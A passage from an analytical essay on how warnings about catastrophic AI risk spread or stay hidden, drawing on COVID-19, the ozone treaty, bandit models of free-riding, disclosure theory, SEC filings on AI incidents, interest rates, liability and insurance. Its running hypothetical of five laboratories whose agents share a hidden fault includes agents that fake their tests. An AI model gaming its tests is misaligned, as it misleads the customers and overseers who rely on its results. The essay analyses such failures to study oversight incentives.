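3. It is visceral enough to make an impression.
4. It is sudden, so that society has no time to get used to it.
5. It is unexpected, and falls outside what its audience had thought plausible.
6. People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really the cause.
7. It turns people against further AI development, where it might have increased their enthusiasm.
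8. A workable policy is ready, with well-placed advocates.

Large harms can fail this test. A pandemic started with AI help would be sudden and visceral, but investigators might never establish the pathogen's origin, let alone whether a chatbot had helped. Governments might also respond by buying more AI for disease surveillance. Cyberattacks are easier to attribute but less surprising, and companies can answer that defenders need AI too. Technical severity also doesn't decide how much notice people take. In 2015 attackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but this made little impression outside the security world. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, compromised only its billing systems, but the company shut its pipeline as a precaution, and the resulting petrol queues led the White House to get involved.

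The list counts only restraint on AI development as success. Someone who thought better defences were the right answer to AI-assisted hacking would score the same events differently. The list does explain why slow-onset risks are so difficult, since they aren't sudden and people may already half expect them. *Will there be warning shots?* adds a problem of timing. If an AI is weak enough for people to survive its attack, its weakness also lets them blame that model, or the criminal using it, and conclude that a smarter model would have refused.

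### COVID-19 as a test of institutions

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, used the pandemic to test the hope that gradual AI progress would leave time to respond. She argued that a gradual danger should offer experience with milder versions, warning signs, and time to reach agreement, and that COVID-19 had offered all three but most institutions wasted them. Governments had dealt with SARS, a related virus, but did not adapt its lessons to a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, and most failed to use it to stock up on protective equipment. In March 2020, people were still calling the virus overblown. Krakovna concluded that without better institutions, slow progress in AI might not be much safer than fast progress.

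Shah disagreed on several points. Most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick for AI if the decisions stretched over years. The pandemic had also raised new problems, such as worldwide shortages, whereas he expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI systems grew stronger. Researchers could therefore study those causes in weak systems and prevent dangerous systems from being built. After another reader objected that governments had also bungled simple, familiar tasks, Shah conceded that this undercut his point about new problems, but he kept his points about time and prevention. The point about time now looks weaker too, given his more recent view that stages of AI progress could pass much faster once AI systems do the research.

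Krakovna later added evidence on both sides. Britain delayed its response to the Alpha variant so as not to "cancel Christmas", but she believed that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. Practice with similar warnings may help groups respond, which would support Shah's view if AI failures resemble one another.

Soares was more pessimistic. Early in 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy first, as a rehearsal. One aim was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The pandemic had killed millions of people, a laboratory accident was a possible cause, and few researchers stood to lose by a ban. Yet by Soares's account the campaigners had achieved approximately nothing. He saw little reason to expect governments to respond better to a warning about AI,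 which companies would fight much harder to keep developing.

Critics with experience of government replied that Soares was generalising from one failure. Governments had acted on the year 2000 computer bug before it did any harm, paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and set up a system to track asteroids. The critics argued that the response depends on factors such as whether the harm threatens decision-makers personally, arrives at a definite moment, and has an available remedy. They added that major reforms commonly take six to ten years of campaigning, so a verdict after about eighteen months was premature. Soares's defenders answered that controlling AI is harder than any of these tasks and would require governments to do better than they ever have.

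The critics are right that one case cannot settle how governments behave, and by August 2025 the United States did seem inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, though other countries had not joined in. But the critics' list of successes is also selective, favouring problems with an agreed technical fix. They cite the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as proof that governments can act strongly after a shock. But a shock also gives officials an opening to carry out plans they already had. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that the United States went on to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

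### How the ozone warning led to agreement

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Nobody had yet measured any loss. Grace notes that in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the hypothesis, and that several countries then introduced bans. Yang and Sandberg describe the scientists who first raised the problem as a committed minority whose persistent research and outreach gave larger bodies something to react to. This history fits Grace's account of how concern spreads better than it fits the idea that people wait for an alarm.

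A shock still played a part in the response to ozone loss. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station had fallen steeply each spring. A NASA satellite had recorded the same losses, but its software marked such low readings as probable errors, and NASA's team had not yet published them. In September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic losses, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase them out completely.

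The ozone problem gave people far more time than COVID-19 did. Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty, while cases of the virus could double within days. Ozone scientists could also track one quantity that independent teams measured in the same units, and a theory predicted which way it would move. Acting on the warning required little from the public, whereas lockdowns disrupted almost everyone's life. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes.

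Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few producers. But it has no equivalent of the ozone reading, because laboratories run different tests and disagree about what a bad result means. The time available could be anywhere between the two cases. The incentives differ most, because DuPont could give up CFCs and still sell refrigerants, while an AI developer that holds back a more capable model gives up the product its customers pay for.

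## Why holders of evidence may not look for it or disclose it

University chemists build careers by publishing what they find, so Molina and Rowland had good reason to announce their calculation about CFCs. But an AI laboratory that suspects a fault in its own agents has to pay people to look for it, and may lose customers or face lawsuits if it reports what they find. Of the five laboratories with the faulty agent, only one investigated, and it did not disclose its four clear cases.

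### Leaving the search to others

Once one laboratory discovers a fault that all five agents share, the others can check for it with little effort, so each has a reason to wait. Economists study this problem with "two-armed bandits", in which a player chooses repeatedly between a safe arm that pays a known amount and a risky arm that may turn out better or worse. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) gives several players the same two arms and lets them learn from one another's experiments. This makes information a public good, and players are tempted to leave the experimenting to others.

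*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) simplifies the problem enough to solve it exactly. Its risky arm either never pays or pays at random times. The first success by any player proves to everyone that the arm is good. Until then, each month without one makes all the players less hopeful.

Suppose the five laboratories could each assign a team to try a new method of finding faults in agents, which they think has a 50% chance of working. If it works, a full-time team makes one discovery a year on average, and its discoveries are worth twice as much to its own laboratory as the routine work it would otherwise do. If the method doesn't work, the team finds nothing. The laboratories are impatient, and value a benefit a year away at a little over a third of the same benefit today. For N laboratories acting as one, the best policy is to give up when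 their confidence in the method falls to:

μs ÷ [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

Here s is the value of routine work, g is the value of the search if the method works, and μ is the discount rate divided by the rate of discovery. In this example s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, so the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (N + 2). One laboratory alone would give up when its confidence fell to one third, while five acting jointly would continue until their confidence fell to one seventh.

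If five laboratories each act in their own interest and all follow the same strategy, they also give up when they put the chance that the method works at one third. Together they do about 0.7 years of a team's work, no more than one laboratory would have done alone, compared with 1.8 years if they cooperated. If the method works, they have a 50% chance of abandoning it before the first discovery. Cooperation would cut that chance to 17%.

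The five laboratories also search slowly. By the formulas of Keller and colleagues, each laboratory starts to reduce its search when its confidence is still as high as 48%. At 40%, each spends about 3% of its team's time searching, so all five together search at about a sixth of the pace that a single laboratory with no rivals would maintain.

These results depend on how players respond to one another. Bolton and Harris found an "encouragement effect" that partly offsets free-riding, in which a player experiments more now because the results may lead others to experiment sooner. This effect is absent from the simpler model, where a first success leaves nothing more to learn. But Keller and colleagues showed that players who take turns in ever smaller instalments can do nearly the right amount of searching in total, although still too slowly. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019)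 traces free-riding to an assumption that players respond only to the current evidence and ignore who did the work. If players can punish a shirker by stopping their own experiments, they can overcome free-riding partly or wholly, depending on how the evidence arrives. But they have to see who is shirking, and a laboratory usually can't tell how hard its rivals are looking for faults.

Sharing results can discourage searching. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) models players who see whether others are experimenting but not what they find. These players always experiment more than they would if results were public. A player who has found nothing can keep quiet about it, which leaves the other player hopeful enough to continue. Pooling evidence requires clean results as well as suspicious ones. Sharing both promptly makes the best use of existing evidence but could lead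 laboratories to produce less.

In all of these models, a player who makes a discovery gets the full payoff from its own arm. A laboratory that finds a way to prevent a catastrophe gets only a small part of the benefit, because most of it goes to the rest of the world, so its incentive to search would be weaker than in the example.

Keller and Rady (2015) model a technology whose users can learn its failure rate only from its breakdowns. They give the example of the lithium-ion batteries that caused fires on Boeing's 787, after which Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350. Those fires were public, and the aircraft industry could survive them. An AI laboratory could likewise wait to learn from a rival's agent failing, but this would not help if the first clear failure were a catastrophe for everyone.

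### Using a tool that nobody has checked

In *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption*, Tenev (2025) offers a reason why companies that buy AI agents might not test them before relying on them. Tenev models a manager who wants her workers to check a new tool before they use it. Checking takes effort, and she can't see whether they do it. She pays workers more as soon as they adopt the tool, because she expects them to produce more, and she can punish them only by firing those whose work later fails.

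The manager can credibly threaten to fire workers when only a few use the tool. But she hires the cheapest replacements first, so each further replacement costs more, and beyond some number she would rather keep the workers who failed. The workers know this, so if the tool is useful to more of them than she would replace, nobody checks it.

Suppose a tool has a 90% chance of raising output by half and a 10% chance of ruining everything it is used for. A check of whether the tool works is right nine times out of ten, and everyone who checks gets the same answer. If the workers check and heed the result, the chance that they all fail together falls from 10% to 1%. Average output is only about 3% lower without the check, so a manager who looked at averages would have little warning before the tool failed.

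Even a worker who learned that the tool was bad would still use it, because it brings higher pay and no risk of dismissal. Tenev thinks this may help explain the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had priced bundles of mortgages with a formula, the Gaussian copula, that could understate the risk of many borrowers defaulting at once. Interviews with people in the industry showed that dissatisfaction with such models was widespread as early as 2006, but the industry kept using them. Traders who preferred other models had trouble convincing their own risk controllers. Tenev acknowledges that many finance workers lost their jobs in the crisis, but no single worker could have prevented the crisis by choosing a different formula.

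Tenev also applies the model to generative AI, but says this application is more speculative. The model covers workers in one firm, so extending it to separate companies requires someone in the manager's role, such as a regulator that would close one company for using an untested agent but could not close a whole industry. Tenev cites earlier research on banks that supports the extension. Banks that expect a government to rescue them if they all fail together have a reason to make similar investments. AI deployers may likewise feel safest with the agent that everyone else uses, so the most popular agent could be one that few of them have examined.

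One of Tenev's remedies is a publicly known order of punishment. A traffic officer can stop only one car, but if drivers know the officer will stop the first car in any speeding group, nobody wants to lead and the group breaks up. A firm could similarly commit to dismissing the most senior person in any group whose work fails. Paying workers by results would also help, provided the results are known before workers are paid or the firm can reclaim bonuses. With a slow-onset risk, however, the failure might come years after the people who adopted the tool had left.

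### Why silence should give bad news away

A laboratory that does look, and finds something bad, must decide whether to tell anyone. According to a well-known argument, it will have little choice. The usual sources for this argument are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom showed that buyers will expect any information a seller withholds to be unfavourable.

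Suppose the five laboratories have tested their agents and received safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Customers know these are the scores but not which laboratory received which. If no laboratory discloses its score, customers treat every agent as a 3.

1. The laboratory with a 5 loses by this, so it publishes its score.
2. Customers now know that the silent agents average 2.5, so the laboratory with a 4 publishes too.
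3. The silent agents now average 2, and the laboratory with a 3 publishes.
4. The last two average 1.5, and the laboratory with a 2 publishes.

Only the laboratory with a score of 1 has still not disclosed, so customers can infer its score. Economists call this process unravelling. It doesn't require a law forcing companies to disclose, but something has to stop them from lying. If it worked for safety findings, ordinary competition would lead companies to disclose them.

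### How bad news stays hidden

Unravelling requires customers to know that every laboratory has a score. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that it fails when outsiders can't tell whether a firm has any evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates this with a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether a silent seller got bad results or learned nothing.

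In the example, suppose all scores are equally likely but each laboratory has only a 50% chance of having a usable result. Laboratories with a 3 or more publish, while those with a 1 or 2 stay silent. Of the silent laboratories, 71% have no result and 29% are hiding a bad one. Customers who understand this treat an agent with no published score as about a 2.6, which is better than either hidden score. If the chance of having a result rose to 90%, they would treat silence as about a 1.7, and only a laboratory with a 1 would gain by hiding it. Outsiders therefore benefit from knowing that a laboratory has run a test, even before they know the result.

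The odd log entries fit Dye's case well. Customers don't know whether a laboratory has searched its logs, and most laboratories that stay silent may have nothing to disclose. A laboratory that expects a bad result can also avoid searching, so that it has no finding to conceal and no record of the fault that a court could later demand. The prospect of having to disclose a finding can therefore discourage people from looking for it.

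Disclosure can also harm the laboratory. A full account of a fault may show rivals how to fix their own agents, reveal how the laboratory trained its agent, or give injured customers written proof of what the laboratory knew. When disclosure can do such harm, outsiders can no longer infer the worst from silence, because a laboratory with moderately good news might also decide not to publish it.

Evidence may go undisclosed even if more laboratories have it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) studied several informed parties who try to influence the same audience in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Under some conditions, when disclosure is costly, each party reveals less if it expects the others to reveal more, and the audience can end up worse informed after another party joins. When concealment is costly instead, each party reveals more if it expects the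 others to do so. A penalty for hiding evidence could therefore have a different effect from a subsidy that covers only part of the cost of publishing it.

Unravelling also needs an audience that will punish developers for staying silent. Customers care strongly whether an agent fakes its tests, because the resulting errors would harm them. They have less reason to pay extra for an agent that slightly lowers a risk to the whole world, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Even if customers knew that every laboratory had evidence about such a risk, they might not reward those that published it.

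### What companies tell investors about AI

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares what companies told American investors about AI with what went wrong. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be held liable for misleading statements.

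The researchers took 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. They collected 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI in at least one of the incidents. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident to one of 24 types of risk and looked for the same types in the filings. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed both before and after the incident. The researchers checked whether the filings in force when each of these incidents began warned of that type of risk, and whether the next regular filing did. They also counted an incident as disclosed afterwards if the company reported it in a filing about current events.

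| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only after | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only before | 7 (0.4%) |
| Neither before nor after | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of that type of harm in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of harm in any filing before or after.

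The two incidents reflect a wider pattern. Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand for 67% of system failures, in which AI made errors, broke down or came under attack. They had done so for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power. The second group had only 169 incidents, but the gap is too wide to be chance. The researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year and counted how many the company would then have disclosed beforehand. Shuffling gave 54% for system failures and 29% for social harms, while the actual figures were 62% and 1%. The gap also appeared within single companies. Microsoft, for example, had disclosed the risk beforehand for 60% of its system failures and none of its social harms.

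Disclosure has improved quickly for some risks. The share of incidents whose type of risk went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For system failures, it fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For harms to social systems, it hardly changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

Filings changed little after an incident. For 845 incidents, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after. In 88% of these cases, they left the passage unchanged or changed it without adding anything about the risk. Companies themselves reported 33 of all 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in SEC filings, though they may have told another regulator or their customers about others.

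This pattern fits the view that companies disclose what could cost them money. System failures can lead to recalls and lost sales, whereas nobody in particular can sue over damage to public debate. Fraud is an exception among risks that might seem to threaten a company, since companies did not disclose this type of risk in 42% of fraud incidents. Many fraud incidents involved outsiders using a platform to cheat its users, who bore the loss. Securities law does not require companies to list harms to society that leave investors unaffected, so omitting them is not necessarily concealment or a breach of duty. Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures but not costs, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or the company kept the cost quiet.

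Using language models to classify the material could also have introduced errors. A human coder agreed closely with Claude on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, and independent coders confirmed 89 of 94 sampled matches in which companies had disclosed the risk before and after. Using seven broader risk categories instead of 24 makes companies look better but doesn't change the main result, since 42% of incidents still had no matching disclosure.

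The selection of companies and incidents is a bigger limitation here. The matched sample excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The databases also depend on press coverage, so every incident in them was already public. A few odd entries in an internal log would not appear, so the study can't show how often laboratories hold such evidence without telling anyone. It is better evidence about which harms companies acknowledge once outsiders can see them.

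### Concealment before disasters

In a 2016 book, Sornette and Dmitry Chernov reviewed more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters, including the Bhopal chemical leak and the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Summarising the review in *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) writes that signs of danger existed, but fear of blame, badly designed incentives and organisational culture suppressed them. He and Chernov identified more than thirty recurring causes, such as managers who did not want to hear bad news and regulators who had grown too close to the industries they supervised. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, argues that colleagues can stay silent even when they believe a warning, because backing it would expose their own conduct to scrutiny.

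These causes operate inside organisations, but the disclosure models treat a firm as one person who knows everything its employees know. A laboratory's chief executive might sincerely tell regulators that there was no sign of a fault, because the engineer who found odd log entries never reported them. Giving the company stronger incentives to disclose would not help much if the information never reached anyone who dealt with outsiders.

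The cases can be read in different ways, however. Sornette presents *Challenger* as an example of suppressed information. Engineers had data showing that O-ring damage rose sharply in cold weather, and by his account managers ignored the trend. In Vaughan's account, people had discussed the damage openly for years and grown used to it. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the contractor argued against launching, and managers overruled them. The decision-makers had heard the warning, so more disclosure within the organisation might have made no difference.

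Like Turner's cases, Chernov and Sornette's all ended in disaster, so they can't show how much concealment adds to the risk. Suppose people concealed warnings before 90% of disasters. If they also did so in 30% of similar organisations that never had a disaster, concealment would have a likelihood ratio of 3 as a predictor of disaster. If that figure were also 90%, the ratio would be 1 and concealment would predict nothing. With more than thirty possible causes to look for, an investigator could probably find several in almost any large organisation. To learn how common concealment is in organisations that had no disaster, researchers would have to search them just as hard for hidden warnings, but public inquiries seldom have a reason to examine them.

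## Whether prices, liability and insurance carry the warning

Markets can spread information that nobody chooses to disclose. A trader who learns that a tin mine has flooded can keep the news to herself and buy tin, and her buying raises the price for everyone else. Liability and insurance also work through prices, because they can turn a possible future harm into a present cost for a company. If these mechanisms worked for AI, the five laboratories might become more careful about their faulty agents without comparing logs.

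### How prices combine knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the main problem for an economy is how to use knowledge that no single mind holds. Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places, as when a shipper knows which vessels are sailing half empty. A central board could not simply collect it, because turning it into statistics would remove details that decisions depend on.

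Hayek thought that prices solve much of the problem. Suppose a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. The few people who know about it switch supplies or bid for more, and the price rises. Other users then economise, makers of substitutes get more orders, and tens of thousands of people adjust without knowing what happened. Hayek found it significant that the cause doesn't matter, because everyone else should use less tin whether supply has fallen or demand has risen.

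A price can carry a warning only if people with relevant knowledge can trade on it and profit when they are right. An engineer who found odd entries in a laboratory's logs would have trouble doing either. If the laboratory's shares traded publicly, insider-trading law would probably stop her from selling them, and a private laboratory has no public shares to sell. Hayek also allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may be the best holder of scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them. Finding the log entries takes local knowledge, but working out whether they point to a shared fault is closer to science, so his case for markets is weaker for that second task.

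### Why nobody can collect on extinction

A contract that pays $100 in ten years if humanity is extinct by then is worth nothing, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%, because nobody would be alive to collect. A contract that pays $100 if humanity survives is worth the same to its owner as an ordinary bond that pays $100 on the same date, because she would collect in every future in which she could spend the money. The table shows what each would be worth to a buyer, leaving out ordinary interest.

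| What the buyer gets in ten years | Worth now if extinction is impossible | Worth now if the chance of extinction is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if humanity is extinct | $0 | $0 |
| $100 if humanity has survived | $100 | $80 |
| $100 from an ordinary bond | $100 | $80 |

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) gives a general form of this result. Investors value a payout by what the money will be worth to them when they receive it, and after extinction it would be worth nothing. The price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date therefore depends only on what investors expect in futures where money still has value. The survival contract costs the same as the bond at either level of risk, so comparing their prices does not show how large the risk is.

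However, both lose a fifth of their value when the risk rises to 20%. A buyer who pays $80 for a bond that returns $100 ten years later earns about 2.3% a year. The danger has raised the interest rate, so markets can reflect it indirectly.

### Interest rates as a test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to find out what markets expect from AI. They started from the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics, and treated the risk of extinction as one reason why people discount the future. Written as a separate term, it gives:

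real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction + (growth in consumption ÷ σ)

Here σ measures how willing people are to move their spending from one year to another. People who expect to die soon or become much richer have less reason to save, and when people save less, interest rates rise. If σ is 1 and impatience and growth are both 1% a year, the interest rate is 2%. Adding an annual extinction risk of 1% would raise it to about 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for AI that transforms the economy, would raise it to 31% even with no risk of extinction.

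Share prices would be harder to interpret than interest rates. In the formula, the prospect of extinction and the prospect of an AI boom both raise interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom could push share prices up through higher profits or down through higher interest rates.

The test also gives traders a way to profit before a catastrophe. Someone who thinks other investors underrate the risk can bet that bond prices will fall. If the real rate on a bond with a single payment in 30 years rose from 1.6% to 2.6%, the bond would lose about a quarter of its value. But the trader gains only if other investors come to share her view early enough for her to enjoy the money.

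Some evidence links expected growth to interest rates. Using data from many countries, Chow and colleagues found that when forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rates.

The evidence on extinction risk is much thinner. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both groups were responding to the prospect of their own deaths, which would leave their families and the financial system in place. The Cold War is a closer precedent, but the accounts of it conflict. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish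 cited studies in which people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. In the paper, they report that fear of war was associated with higher saving in American data but lower saving across 19 countries.

People who expect a catastrophe may also not behave as the formula assumes. They might keep saving for the futures in which they survive, since their savings could help them only in those futures.

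### What the rates have done so far

The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. He thought monetary policy probably explained the rise since the pandemic, and AI companies' borrowing was probably adding to it. He was confident that markets did not expect 30% growth soon, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%.

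A serious risk of extinction would be just as hard to detect. An annual risk of 1% adds up to a 26% chance of extinction over 30 years, yet it would raise the interest rate by less than the rate rose between the end of 2022 and March 2026. A 10% chance spread evenly over 30 years, about what Shah's 2019 guess allowed for, would add a third of a percentage point. Ordinary changes in monetary policy could easily hide an increase that small.

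A rise in interest rates also would not show a laboratory whether investors expected prosperity or extinction, and the laboratory should respond to those very differently. Users of tin, by contrast, should respond in the same way to a lost mine and a new source of demand.

More recent evidence casts doubt on whether news about AI raises interest rates. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier. Around the other 13, when the forecast moved later, yields did not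 change by a statistically significant amount.

In a simple version of the standard model, the average release would have lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the annual chance would have fallen by almost three percentage points in total, which Andrews and Farboodi concede may seem surprisingly large. They also found that the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds changed relative to each other, which a change in the chance of an extreme outcome could not cause by itself.

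Low interest rates have possible explanations other than investors becoming gloomier about growth or calmer about extinction. The gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income and want safe places to put it. Faster growth might also make the government's debt look safer. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI can enrich owners of risky assets while buyers of safe bonds expect to have less to spend. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If Maresca is right, low rates do not show that investors expect little from AI.

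The bond study covers only 30 dates, and its result can lose statistical significance if certain sets of two or three dates are left out. The study is good evidence that investors pay attention to AI, but not of how dangerous they think it is.

### Why informed traders may wait

A bet against bonds pays only once other investors agree with it, so a trader who is right too early may lose money. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier studied a similar problem in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003). In their model, the price of an asset rises above its true value, and professional traders find this out one after another. No trader can burst the bubble alone, and the price falls only when enough of them have sold, or eventually for some outside reason. A trader who has just found out does not know how many others already know.

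A trader who knows that an asset is overpriced compares what she would gain by keeping it with what she would lose in a crash. Suppose the price is rising by 2% a month more than a safe investment would earn, and a crash would take 20% off it. Keeping the asset for another month is worthwhile if the chance of a crash in that month is below 10%. She will therefore keep it if she thinks that many others have yet to find out. Other traders reason the same way, so the bubble can continue long after enough of them know about it to end it. It can continue even after they all know, because they lack common knowledge and cannot tell when the others will sell.

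News can end the bubble by giving traders a shared moment to sell, even if it contains little new information. Some evidence suggests that professionals do ride bubbles. Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in 2004 that hedge funds invested heavily in technology shares during the dot-com boom, and often reduced their holdings of particular shares before the prices of those shares collapsed.

Laboratories could similarly delay acting on a danger that each has recognised. Suppose all five have privately concluded that their agents are unsafe, but none knows whether or when the others did. A laboratory that withdraws its agent early loses sales for as long as the others keep selling theirs, so each has a reason to wait. A public incident could prompt them to act together even if they learned nothing new from it, which is one way a warning shot might work.

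An AI laboratory has less reason than a trader in a bubble to get out before the danger arrives. A trader who sells just before a crash keeps her profit and avoids the loss, so the fear of selling too late eventually helps to end the bubble. A laboratory that withdraws its agent just before another laboratory's agent causes a catastrophe still suffers the catastrophe. Selling also corrects the wrong price, whereas withdrawing one agent leaves the others running.

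### Harm that exceeds a company's assets

Under liability, a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for faults, even when nobody else suspects them or trades on a warning. But Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this reason weakens when the harm could exceed the company's assets. The company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount.

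Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause $10 trillion in harm. It could pay for at most a tenth of that harm. A precaution that cut the annual chance of the disaster from 2% to 1% would prevent an expected $100 billion of harm a year, but would save the company only $10 billion in expected payments. If the precaution cost $15 billion a year, the company would reject it, although society would gain more than six times the cost.

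Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. If the law required this precaution, a company that took it would not be liable. The company would save 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion, so it would accept the $15 billion cost. But the court would need to know what a careful company should have done, and it might not know this for a new kind of fault. Neither rule could be applied after human extinction, because no court would be left.

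### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. His proposal applies when an AI system causes harm that a company can afford to pay for, but in a way that suggests the harm could have been too large for anyone to insure. The company would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

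Suppose the faulty agents cause 100 accidents that each do $10 million of harm, and the same fault carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 billion. Spreading this over the 100 accidents would add $100 million in punitive damages to each. The laboratories could afford these payments, and together the laboratories would bear the full expected cost of the risk.

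Courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If a court in this example put the chance at one in 100,000, the punitive damages would fall from $100 million to $1 million per accident. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is ten times the compensation, so a plan like Weil's might need new legislation and could still face a constitutional challenge.

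Like Shah's optimistic argument, the proposal depends on the causes of a catastrophe producing milder problems first. Without these near misses, courts would have nothing to punish. Heavy damages could also give laboratories another reason not to search their logs.

### When an insurer makes its clients safer

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer adds its money to what the company can pay and has a reason to check how the company behaves. But insurance also gives the company less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, though he says it did not fund the research.

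Insurers can influence a client by making it bear part of each loss, basing its premium on its own risk, monitoring it, and refusing to cover it unless it follows certain practices. Some have paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. But Trout also cites research on insurers that charged too little to win business, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

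An insurer could also pool evidence that its clients would not share with one another. Suppose one insurer covered all five laboratories and required each to search its logs and report the result. With five suspicious findings, it would put the chance of a common fault at 63%, as in the earlier calculation. Five separate insurers with one finding each would put it at 9.5%. If the fault would give each laboratory a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion claim, the single insurer would expect to lose $630 million a year on each laboratory, while each separate insurer would expect to lose $95 million a year on its one laboratory.

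A laboratory would not need to see its rivals' logs to get this warning, because its premium would reflect them. This is close to what Hayek described, except that one well-informed organisation would set the price. Competition between insurers could undo the benefit, because an insurer that discovered a fault would have little reason to tell the others, and a laboratory that disliked its premium could move to an insurer that knew less.

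Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm more than just a product's buyers. Customers can abandon a faulty product, so markets already give companies some reason to prevent ordinary accidents. Markets give them much less reason to prevent rare disasters, which managers are also likely to underestimate. He sees further problems in frontier AI, where a developer pays the initial cost of safety research while its rivals share the benefit, companies are racing for market share, and one company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation.

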